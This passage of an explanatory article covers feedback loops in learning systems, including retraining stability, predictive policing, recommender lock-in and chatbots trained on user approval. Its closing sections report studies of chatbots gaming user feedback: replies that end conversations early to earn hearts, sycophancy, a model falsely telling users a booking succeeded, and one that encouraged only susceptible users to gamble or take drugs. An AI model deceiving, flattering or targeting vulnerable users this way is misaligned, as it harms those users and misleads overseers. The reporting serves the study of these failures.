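| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

With fresh readings, a step of 1.2 would have cut the deviation from 10 to 0.4 in two rounds.

The formula comes from the case where the swings neither grow nor shrink, so the deviation is a wave of constant height that advances by some angle θ each round. The change in the deviation from one round to the next is also a wave, 2·sin(θ/2) times as high. This change equals the correction, which is η times as high as the deviation, so η = 2·sin(θ/2). The change and the correction must also coincide in time, which happens when d + ½ rounds make up a quarter of a full swing. Therefore θ = π/(2d+1), and a full swing takes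 4d + 2 rounds. If a metric swings with a period of roughly four times the reporting delay, an operator has some reason to suspect that the delay is the cause.

*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) both derive this limit for neural networks trained across many processors. When the processors don't wait for one another, they compute corrections from weights that are several updates old. With a delay of ten updates, the limit is a step size of 0.15, and a simulation in *PipeMare* diverged at 0.2.

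Giladi and colleagues also tested a real image classifier. They trained it without delay for 10,000 passes through the data, until it had settled, then introduced a delay, changed the step size and checked whether the network left the solution it had found. The largest safe step fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts for all but the shortest delays. In a separate test on handwritten digits, with a delay of 32 updates, training did not converge at any step size above 0.05. Momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, narrowed the safe range further in their calculations. These were training loops in which the researchers set the delay, whereas a fraud filter's delay depends on when customers read their statements. However, the inverse relationship also held in numerical calculations with randomly varying delays.

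If the outcome also responds to the model, with a loop gain of g, then η(1 − g) replaces η in the stability limit. For a gain of −1.2, the step size must stay below 0.91 with fresh readings, 0.45 with readings one round old and 0.28 with readings two rounds old. For a gain of 1.2, no positive step size can stabilise the loop, even with fresh readings, and delay only slows the divergence. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) proves a continuous-time version of this slowing effect, in which old gradients slow a model's escape from an unstable point.

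Late data are less dangerous to a system that retrains fully than to one that keeps adjusting its current setting, because full retraining replaces the old prediction instead of adding a correction to it. If a service refits its model each round to data that are d rounds old, then x(t+1) = s + g·x(t−d). This is equivalent to d + 1 separate copies of the original loop, updated in turn, and each update multiplies that copy's deviation by g. The loop therefore settles whenever |g| is below 1, however long the delay, but takes d + 1 times as long as it would without delay.

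### Noise and short evaluation windows

Now let the readings be fresh but noisy, with independent errors of variance σ², and let the right value stay fixed. A system that moves a share η of the way towards each reading keeps 1 − η of its old deviation and takes on η times the new error. Once the variance V of its deviation has stopped changing, it must satisfy

V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η).

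This variance persists however long the loop runs. Suppose the noise in a clip's recorded watch time has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, so σ² is 100. With a step size of η = 0.1, the variance of the prediction is 5.3, which gives a typical error of 2.3 seconds. With η = 1, the prediction copies the latest reading, and its typical error is the full 10 seconds.

Delay increases the error from noise well before it makes the loop unstable. When readings are one round old, the same kind of calculation gives a variance of η(1 + η)σ²/((1 − η)(2 + η)). With a step size of 0.8, this delay raises the typical error from 8 seconds to 16. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* also finds a larger permanent variance when gradients are old.

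Noise alone would argue for a tiny step size. But audiences change, and a system that takes tiny steps falls behind. If the right value drifts by v each round, the prediction ends up trailing it by v/η on average. For a drift of one second per round and the same noise as before:

| Step size | Average lag | Typical error from noise | Combined error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 s | 2.3 s | 10.3 s |
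| 0.31 | 3.2 s | 4.3 s | 5.4 s |
| 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 10.0 s |

The smallest and largest steps in the table do about equally badly, for opposite reasons. A step of about 0.31 is best here. The best step is larger when drift is faster and smaller when there is more noise, but an operator usually has only rough estimates of drift and noise.

Choosing the length of an evaluation window involves the same trade-off. Averaging the last n readings leaves exactly as much noise, and as much lag behind a steady drift, as a step size of 2/(n + 1). A step of 0.1 corresponds to a window of 19 rounds, and a step of 1 to a window of one. If a round is a day, the one-day window shows the effect of yesterday's change this morning, while the 19-day average takes weeks to reflect it fully. Short windows therefore appeal especially to teams that want to ship the next change, but the one-day window has 19 times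 the variance, and many of the resulting adjustments respond to chance variation from the previous day.

Long windows can also destabilise a loop if they average errors measured under old settings. An autobidder that corrects its bid by a multiple of its average overspend during the last 19 rounds is partly correcting for bids it no longer makes. To keep the loop stable, that multiple, the step size, must stay below about 0.26, compared with 2 for a bidder that uses only the latest round. Smoothing the signal without reducing the step size may therefore start an oscillation.

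When the readings depend on the predictions, a loop gain near 1 also amplifies the noise. Full retraining at a gain of g turns noise of variance σ² into a variance of σ²/(1 − g²), which is 1.3σ² at a gain of 0.5 and 5.3σ² at a gain of 0.9.

### Populations that respond gradually

The theory of retraining described earlier assumes that people finish responding to one model before the operator trains the next. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped that assumption. In their version the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data. A single sensitivity ε covers both influences: it limits how far the new data can move for a given change in the model, and also for a given change in the old data. With the smoothness β and curvature γ as before, retraining is now sure to converge if

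ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

whereas the original condition was εβ/γ < 1.

Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is needed. The outcome in each round is 1 + ε·(previous outcome) + ε·(forecast), and retraining under squared error sets the next forecast equal to the latest outcome. Each retraining therefore multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by 2ε. When ε is 0.6, forecasts that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 and keep growing. If the previous outcome did not affect the next one, they would settle at 2.5.

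The tighter limit can be interpreted as accounting for effects that build up over several rounds. If the operator left one model in place, its total effect on the data could reach ε/(1 − ε) instead of ε. In the example, a forecast one unit higher raises the next outcome by 0.6 but eventually raises outcomes by 1.5. Substituting ε/(1 − ε) for ε in the original condition gives exactly the new one. An operator who measures the response to a model after a single round will therefore underestimate the gain in a loop like this.

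A gradual response can also stabilize a loop. Brown and colleagues describe a population in which the new data blend a share 1 − δ of the old data with a share δ of the data that people would eventually produce under the current model. For the one-number loop, each retraining then multiplies the deviation by 1 − δ(1 − g), so δ acts like a step size. With a gain of g = −1.2, retraining swung ever more widely when everyone responded at once. If the data move only halfway each round (δ = 0.5), the factor is −0.1 and the loop settles almost immediately. The general condition would not have guaranteed that this loop would settle, because it ignores the sign of the response and uses one ε to cover the influence of both the old data and the current model.

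In another case, k groups respond with different delays. Group 1 reacts to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and so on. The original condition, εβ/γ < 1, is still enough for convergence. The operator can retrain every round or wait k rounds for all the groups to catch up.

Brown and colleagues compared these two schedules on the credit dataset described earlier, using three groups that each started as a copy of the whole dataset. They tried three response strengths. Waiting took more rounds at every strength but needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker ones. At those two strengths, accuracy reached a high level well before the model stopped changing. At the middle strength, under either schedule, the group that responded first received about 2% more favourable predictions than the last group over the first ten rounds, after which the gap closed. The researchers again devised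 the response rule themselves, and they say an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed rule exists, let alone measure its sensitivity.

Some guarantees hold without any such rule. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that such an algorithm keeps this property even when the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. But the deployed models may never settle. The guarantee also compares them with a fixed model on the data that arose, although deploying the fixed model would have produced different data.

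### Lessons from adaptive control

Engineers met many of these problems earlier in adaptive controllers, which tune their own settings while running a system whose behaviour the designer knows only roughly. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field back seven decades.

The X-15, an American rocket plane, was a severe test of the idea. It flew from dense air to above 350,000 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so a correction that suited one altitude could be far too weak or too strong at another. One of the three aircraft had a controller that adjusted its own gain. In flight control, gain means the strength of the correction, which is η here, not the loop gain g. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the system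 began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. This let it search for the stability limit without information about the aerodynamics. The controller flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain version for flights out of the atmosphere.

Delay caused trouble even before the first flight. Engineers had to add a filter to stop the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency, but the filter delayed the corrections, which produced limit cycles. They found an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

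A fault in the performance signal was more serious. Large or rapid pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the controller used to set its gain. When the controller could not detect the oscillation, it raised the gain beyond the safe value. The control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow, which delayed the corrections further and kept the oscillation going. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

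On 15 November 1967 the same aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the sequence. Arcing in an experiment not tested for flight conditions disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin near the top of its flight and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the controller went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

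Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original accident board's recommendations included a heading display for ground staff and vertigo screening for pilots. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) explains that NASA reopened the case decades later, partly to settle how the adaptive controller had failed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that loads from the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations, but Adams, under an extreme workload, apparently forgot. The flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

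In the 1980s Charles Rohrs and co-authors found a more general weakness. Theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable by assuming that the designer's simplified model had the right form. Rohrs and his co-authors added small, fast lags like those that real machines have and designers leave out. Certain input signals, or even a constant disturbance, could then make the controller raise its gain until the neglected lags destabilised the system. A constant disturbance has this effect because it leaves an error that no setting can remove, so the controller keeps strengthening its correction. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) revisits this counterexample and shows that limiting the adjustable settings to a suitable range, calculated in advance, keeps the system bounded for a specified class of neglected lags.

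## Systems that see only the results of their own choices

Feedback can be late or noisy, but many systems get none at all on the options they reject. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is called selective feedback. It misleads systems that count results without adjusting for how often they observed each option, and also systems that adjust correctly but stop observing too soon.

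### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident on patrol, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for a district with 55% of the crime to get 55% of the patrols.

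Let p be A's share of the n balls, which is also the chance that the next patrol goes there. Let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds an incident in A and in B. The urn gains an A ball with probability p·a, which raises p by (1 − p)/(n + 1). It gains a B ball with probability (1 − p)·b, which lowers p by p/(n + 1). The expected change in p is therefore

[p·a·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·b·p]/(n + 1) = p(1 − p)(a − b)/(n + 1).

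Suppose a is 0.55 and b is 0.45. The expected change in p is positive at every value between 0 and 1, including the correct one, 0.55. District A gains records both because patrols there find more and because more patrols go there. The only fixed points are p = 0 and p = 1, and only p = 1 is stable. Ensign and colleagues show that the busier district ends up with all the patrols however small the difference between the districts, using 11% and 10% as their example.

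If the two rates are equal, the expected change is zero at every split, so every split is a fixed point and the long-run split depends on chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Starting with more records keeps the split closer to the historical one, whether or not the historical split was right.

The long run can be very long, because each new ball changes the share less than the one before. Starting with ten balls of each colour and following the expected change, without random variation, gives these figures for rates of 0.55 and 0.45:

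| A's share of patrols | Patrols needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 270 |
| 70% | 2,900 |
| 80% | 49,000 |
| 90% | 3.7 million |

Forgetting old records speeds this up greatly. To imitate software trained on a recent window of data, Ensign and colleagues also gave each ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day. With the rates above, the urn then holds only about 50 balls, and A's expected share reaches 90% after roughly 1,000 patrols. Chance matters more in a small urn. If all the balls of one colour happen to vanish, the officer never visits that district again.

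### Correcting for the chance of a visit

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is simple. When a patrol finds an incident, the software draws a second ball and keeps the record only if the two colours differ. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the incidents found in A but only 10% of those found in B. The urn now gains an A ball with probability p·a·(1 − p) and a B ball with probability (1 − p)·b·p. The patrol shares cancel, and new balls arrive in the ratio a to b. The expected change becomes

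p(1 − p)[a − (a + b)p]/(n + 1).

This is zero at p = a/(a + b), positive below that point and negative above it. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the urn therefore has a stable fixed point at 55%.

With 90% of patrols in A, the correction discards five of every six incidents. The software could instead keep every record and divide its weight by the probability of the visit, a method that survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. An incident in B would then count nine times as much as one in A, so a few chance finds in B could change the estimate considerably. Neither method works for a district with no patrols.

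Residents also report crimes, regardless of where police patrol. If those reports match the true rates, they stop the runaway feedback but leave a bias. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula that puts an uncorrected urn with the same two rates at 57% in the long run when reports and discoveries have equal weight, and at 73% when reports have only a tenth of the weight.

### How closely this matches real policing

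Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures for Oakland, California, from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had estimated drug use there from public-health data. The district with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the runner-up with 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district. It ended up with all the patrols when only discovered incidents counted, but its share settled near 56.7% with the correction.

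The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system whose model treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. They retrained it every simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents, and its forecasts over a year varied wildly from run to run. Filtering the incidents in the same way, without changing the model, brought the forecasts close to the correct share, although they remained noisy.

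In these runs, Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if Oakland adopted the software. The incidents came from their estimates, not from officers whom the software had sent out, so the runs are not evidence of what happened in any police force. Drug offences also favour the argument, because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. Burglaries usually do, so a system trained on burglary reports should have a weaker loop.

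In other respects, real policing may be harder to correct than the model. The urn assumes that patrols and residents both record crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is noisy and varies by area and type of crime. Their correction recovers the rate at which patrols record incidents, even if that differs from the true crime rate. If two districts have equal crime but officers record 60% of the offences they come across in A and 30% in B, the corrected urn still sends two-thirds of patrols to A.

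### Lock-in after one unlucky draw

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of patrols would also correct the urn model, provided that officers kept visiting both districts. It would not help a system that stops visiting one of them, such as a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the best average so far.

Suppose a video service has two clips. On average, 60% of viewers finish clip A and 50% finish clip B, but the service doesn't know this. It shows each clip once, then always shows the one with the higher average so far. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the first viewer of A gives up and the first viewer of B watches to the end. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1, so the service shows B. Later viewers will pull B's average down towards 50%, but it can never fall to 0, so the service never shows A again. Every record is accurate and the average for B becomes very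 precise, yet the service is locked into the worse clip. A greedy learner like this one corrects its overestimates because it keeps choosing the options it overrates, but it may never return to an option it underrates.

More starting data makes lock-in less likely, but the risk falls slowly when the options are close in quality. With ten trials of each clip, the chance that all ten viewers of A give up is only about 1 in 10,000, but lock-in can happen without that. A's average only has to start below B's, and B's later average then has to stay above A's frozen one. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that with N starting trials of each option, the chance of lock-in is at least of the order of 1/√N, as long as the true gap between the options is smaller than roughly 1/√N. A hundred times as much starting data therefore reduces this minimum only tenfold.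 For larger gaps, the minimum falls exponentially with N times the square of the gap. A greedy learner with plenty of starting data is therefore unlikely to overlook a far better option, but it may well overlook a slightly better one and then do slightly worse on every later choice.

Greedy learning can also work. If customers differ enough and outcomes follow a simple linear pattern, serving them all leads the system to try a variety of options without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for long-run success when the relationships between options are known in advance. Roughly, the system must be able to learn enough about the options it isn't choosing from the outcomes of those it is. For example, a shop may know that one of its two suppliers delivers 90% of orders on time and the other 70%, but not which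 is which. If it settles on the worse supplier, it will eventually see that only about 70% of its orders arrive on time and learn that the other supplier is better.

Even when users each try several options, they may explore too little for the group to find the better one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make a fixed number of choices after seeing everyone's earlier results. One example is a person who asks an AI system for several versions of a CV and keeps the best. Each attempt carries a small penalty, and users explore only as far as it benefits them within their own few attempts. In every setting of the main model, there is a positive probability that the group abandons the better of two options after a few trials, however many attempts each user gets. The paper gives an exception for outcomes without randomness.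 If each user makes two attempts and cares only about the better result, the first user tries both options, and everyone afterwards can see which is better.

### When users and the model adapt to each other

In those models, the options stay the same while people learn about them. By contrast, an AI model changes when its developer retrains it on user interactions, and users also change what they ask for. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, a paper by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies a simplified version of this process. Users adapt strategically to the model, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains greedily, without trying out alternatives. The users and the model share the same objective, so a conflict of interest can't explain a bad result.

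In every instance of the model, the system still has a positive probability of settling on an outcome worse than the best equilibrium. For example, suppose users of a coding assistant get poor results when they ask for large rewrites, so they ask only for small fixes. The developer then has data on small fixes and retrains the model to make better ones. Users have no reason to ask for rewrites again, and the developer has no data to improve them, even if good rewrites would have served everyone better.

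In some instances, the model ends up worse than it began. The paper calls this model deterioration and finds that it affects a non-degenerate subset of instances, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence of settings. Neither result shows how often real products fail this way, since a positive probability can be very small.

Users can also cause selective feedback by choosing between services. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where each user picks the platform that serves them best and each platform learns only from its own users. In some cases, standard learning methods almost surely produce models that are arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a model that serves it well exists.

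### Simulated recommenders

A recommender shows each person a tiny part of its catalogue, so lock-in can easily occur. The most cited simulation is in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each user chose one item per round based on its appeal and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it.

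The researchers compared four common ways of recommending (by popularity, by content, by social ties and by patterns in past choices) with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. They either trained each system once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the tenth. They measured how much more similar users' choices overlapped than they would have under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the extra overlap was mild and faded. With repeated retraining, all four systems made users' choices more alike than their tastes warranted, and the effect grew with each round of retraining without a matching gain in how much users benefited from their choices. Users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap.

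Because users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, the narrowing must come from the lists and the retraining. However, the simulated users already knew, on average, about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. They therefore had little to learn from recommendations, which probably makes the recommender's benefits look smaller than they would be for people facing an unfamiliar catalogue.

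*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a single user whose interests change over time. At each of 5,000 steps, the system showed the user five of 100 items. Each item had its own random increment between −0.01 and 0.01. If the increment was positive, clicking the item raised the user's interest in it by that amount, and ignoring it lowered interest by the same amount. The researchers compared five ways of choosing items and averaged the speed of change over 30 runs. Under every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items with the largest positive increments.

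Even a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes, and did so faster than two standard learning methods that explore. Adding a little noise to its knowledge made it faster still, because it then found items that the user's interests responded to more strongly. This problem differs from the locked-in clip because here the system learns accurately about tastes that it is changing.

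The outcome follows largely from the assumed rule for how interests change. In a simpler linear version that Jiang and colleagues also analyse, each showing multiplies the deviation of interest from its fixed point by the loop gain, 1 + k. If k is positive and the item keeps appearing, the deviation grows without limit, and the recommender determines only how fast. In the main simulation, an item on permanent display could gain up to 50 units of interest in 5,000 steps, while random selection would show it about 250 times and add at most about 2.5. The simulation cannot establish whether real interests behave this way.

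Feedback loops can also make an item's popularity depend on chance. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), one model simulated people choosing among recommended items, and a second model made the recommendations and was repeatedly trained on those choices. The same item could be popular in one run and obscure in another, although the underlying preferences had not changed. A change to the training method made the recommendations more stable and more accurate.

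### Evidence from real services

Experiments on live platforms give much less support for strong narrowing. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, randomly assigned 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media service, to three groups for two weeks. One group got articles selected by an algorithm. The other two got articles their contacts had shared, and only one of these groups could see who had endorsed them. The researchers counted an article as new to a user if its topic, one of 60, was not among those the user had clicked on in the previous month.

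Articles from contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be on a topic new to the user than articles from the algorithm. But among the articles users clicked on, the algorithm's were 2.8% more likely to be on a new topic than those that contacts had shared without endorsements. The odds that users clicked on an article were roughly half as high if its topic was new to them. This suggests that the algorithm partly offset users' own preference for familiar topics.

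The WeChat result counts against a rapid collapse of interests like the one in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but it is weaker evidence about slow loops. Tastes have little time to change in two weeks, the record of past clicks came from a service that already used algorithms, and 60 broad topics would not reveal narrowing within one of them. Randomised tests of this kind also have trouble detecting the effect that Chaney and colleagues simulated, because every group uses a platform with the same history of retraining and there is no group without that history for comparison.

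Short experiments have also found little support for the assumption that exposure changes people. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes a study in which researchers built their own video site and controlled its recommendations. After participants had watched for an average of 23 minutes, the recommendations had made little difference to their political beliefs. This makes it unlikely that recommendations convert people quickly, but it cannot rule out a gradual change over years.

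Other experiments have found that algorithms change the content of feeds in ways that counting topics would not reveal. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Over eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election, feeds ranked by engagement showed people more contentious and political content than feeds in reverse chronological order or feeds designed for diversity. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which the recommender changed whose posts regularly reached users. The recommender appeared to affect which policy issues users thought important, but not which party they identified with.

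The closest field evidence for lock-in comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

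Luo and colleagues explain this by selective feedback. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and therefore rarely showed it to them. The few responses it got were too weak to change its policy. The boost made such videos more likely to enter the feed, users responded, and the recommender gave more weight to related content after the campaign. If this is right, a mature commercial system had been making an error that its ordinary data would not have corrected.

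The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase, but why the increase persisted is less certain. Some users may have got into the habit of watching late at night. Luo and colleagues point to shifts in the mix of recommended content, and to differences between users who had previously seen much or little of it, as signs that the recommender itself had changed. The escape from lock-in also improved the match only by the platform's measure, which is how much people watch. The campaign was meant to encourage users to go to sleep, and those same users watched more at 3 a.m.

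## Training on user approval and engagement

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing clips. Training a chatbot on users' reactions can therefore change the tone, length and content of its replies in whatever direction raises the performance signal. That signal may be a thumbs-up, a heart, or another message from the user.

### From heart emojis to a new chatbot

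*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one pass through such a loop at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers collected a million replies with the conversations that led up to them, adding extra replies with hearts to bring their share to 10%. They used this data to train a reward model (a model whose scores are used to train another model) that estimated the chance of a reply getting a heart.

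The researchers then trained the chatbot itself. For each prompt, it wrote four replies, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot to write replies more like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored replies to separate sets of prompts. A penalty discouraged large changes from the chatbot's original behavior. Meta then gave the new chatbot to users, whose heart reactions could be used to train the next reward model.

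The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers varied only the weight on hearts, and tested three versions on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

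People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The chatbot trained most heavily on hearts therefore said goodbye before users had finished, sometimes several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone.

The reward model had passed a sensible test beforehand. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those ten directly to earn hearts. The test therefore showed that the score predicted hearts across ordinary differences between chatbots, but left open whether it would still do so once Meta trained a chatbot to raise the score.

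### Why a high score becomes less reliable

A reward model is a measurable proxy for the quality one cares about, and optimising any proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose the true quality of candidate replies and the reward model's error are independent, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and add up to the score. The best-scoring of four candidates scores 1.46 on average, and the best of 100 scores 3.55. In both cases, half the average score is quality and half is error. Choosing from 100 candidates instead of four therefore raises the average overestimate from 0.73 to 1.77. True quality rises by the same amount, so this effect alone exaggerates progress but does not reverse it.

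Replies can get worse when training moves the chatbot away from the data that the reward model learned from. In an invented example, replies differ only in their warmth, w. Users' approval is 4w − w², which peaks at w = 2. The benefit to users is 2w − w², which peaks at w = 1 because beyond that point warmth turns into flattery. The reward model is a straight line fitted to users' ratings of all chatbots so far, which have had a warmth between 0 and 1.

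| Warmth | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0 | −8 |

Within the range of the data, the reward model's predictions of approval are nearly right. Beyond that range, predicted approval keeps rising while actual approval levels off and then falls, which is known as over-optimisation of the reward model.

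Collecting new ratings after each update can correct this error. Near the current warmth w, approval has a slope of 4 − 2w. If each update moves the warmth by η times that slope, it multiplies the distance from 2 by 1 − 2η, which is the loop gain. With a step size η of 0.25, the gain is 0.5, and a chatbot's warmth goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. Approval rises at every update, but the benefit rises from 0 to 1, falls to 0.75 and 0.44, and ends at 0. The loop is stable and its reward model is accurate near the end, yet users have gained nothing. The new ratings corrected the error in predicting approval, but not the gap between approval and benefit.

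Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chatbot on a reward model. In RLHF, raters compare two replies, and the reward model learns scores R such that the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. In the simulation, a model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and the reward models trained on its preferences had only 70 or 160 million.

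Over four rounds, over-optimisation tended to shrink, and the simulated raters' scores rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all previous rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round of chatbot training from the original model was robust, whereas versions that continued from the last chatbot often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Because the large model's scores defined what counted as good, the simulation could test only the error that fresh ratings can fix, and not the effect of raters who like being flattered.

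Human ratings can reward sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic replies over more accurate ones that contradicted the user's beliefs.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Users also differ in what they reward, and a chatbot's reply can depend on clues about who is asking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.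 They trained the chatbot on both, then used the new version to generate the next round.

When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, those replies became common within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave low ratings when it reported the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs.

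The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Encouraging everybody would have lost it the approval of the majority, so treating the two groups differently earned the highest total rating. In most runs, the chatbot received a profile that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but training had the same effect when the only visible difference between the groups was whether they liked red or blue. In another version, the opening messages were identical and only the later conversation could reveal the type of user. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

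Two remedies did poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly changed little after training, and did not change when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible.

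These experiments show what behavior training can produce when users reward it, but not how often real users do so. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for harmful choices to reliably lead to better ratings later in the conversation. Nobody had yet reported what happened when a large company gave user ratings more weight in a product.

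### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

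OpenAI did not publish the weights, but Meta's experiment with hearts illustrates how adding a reward reduces the relative weight of the others. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, helpfulness accounts for 70% of the total weight. Adding hearts at 0.3 reduces helpfulness to 54% of the total, even though its weight is still 0.7.

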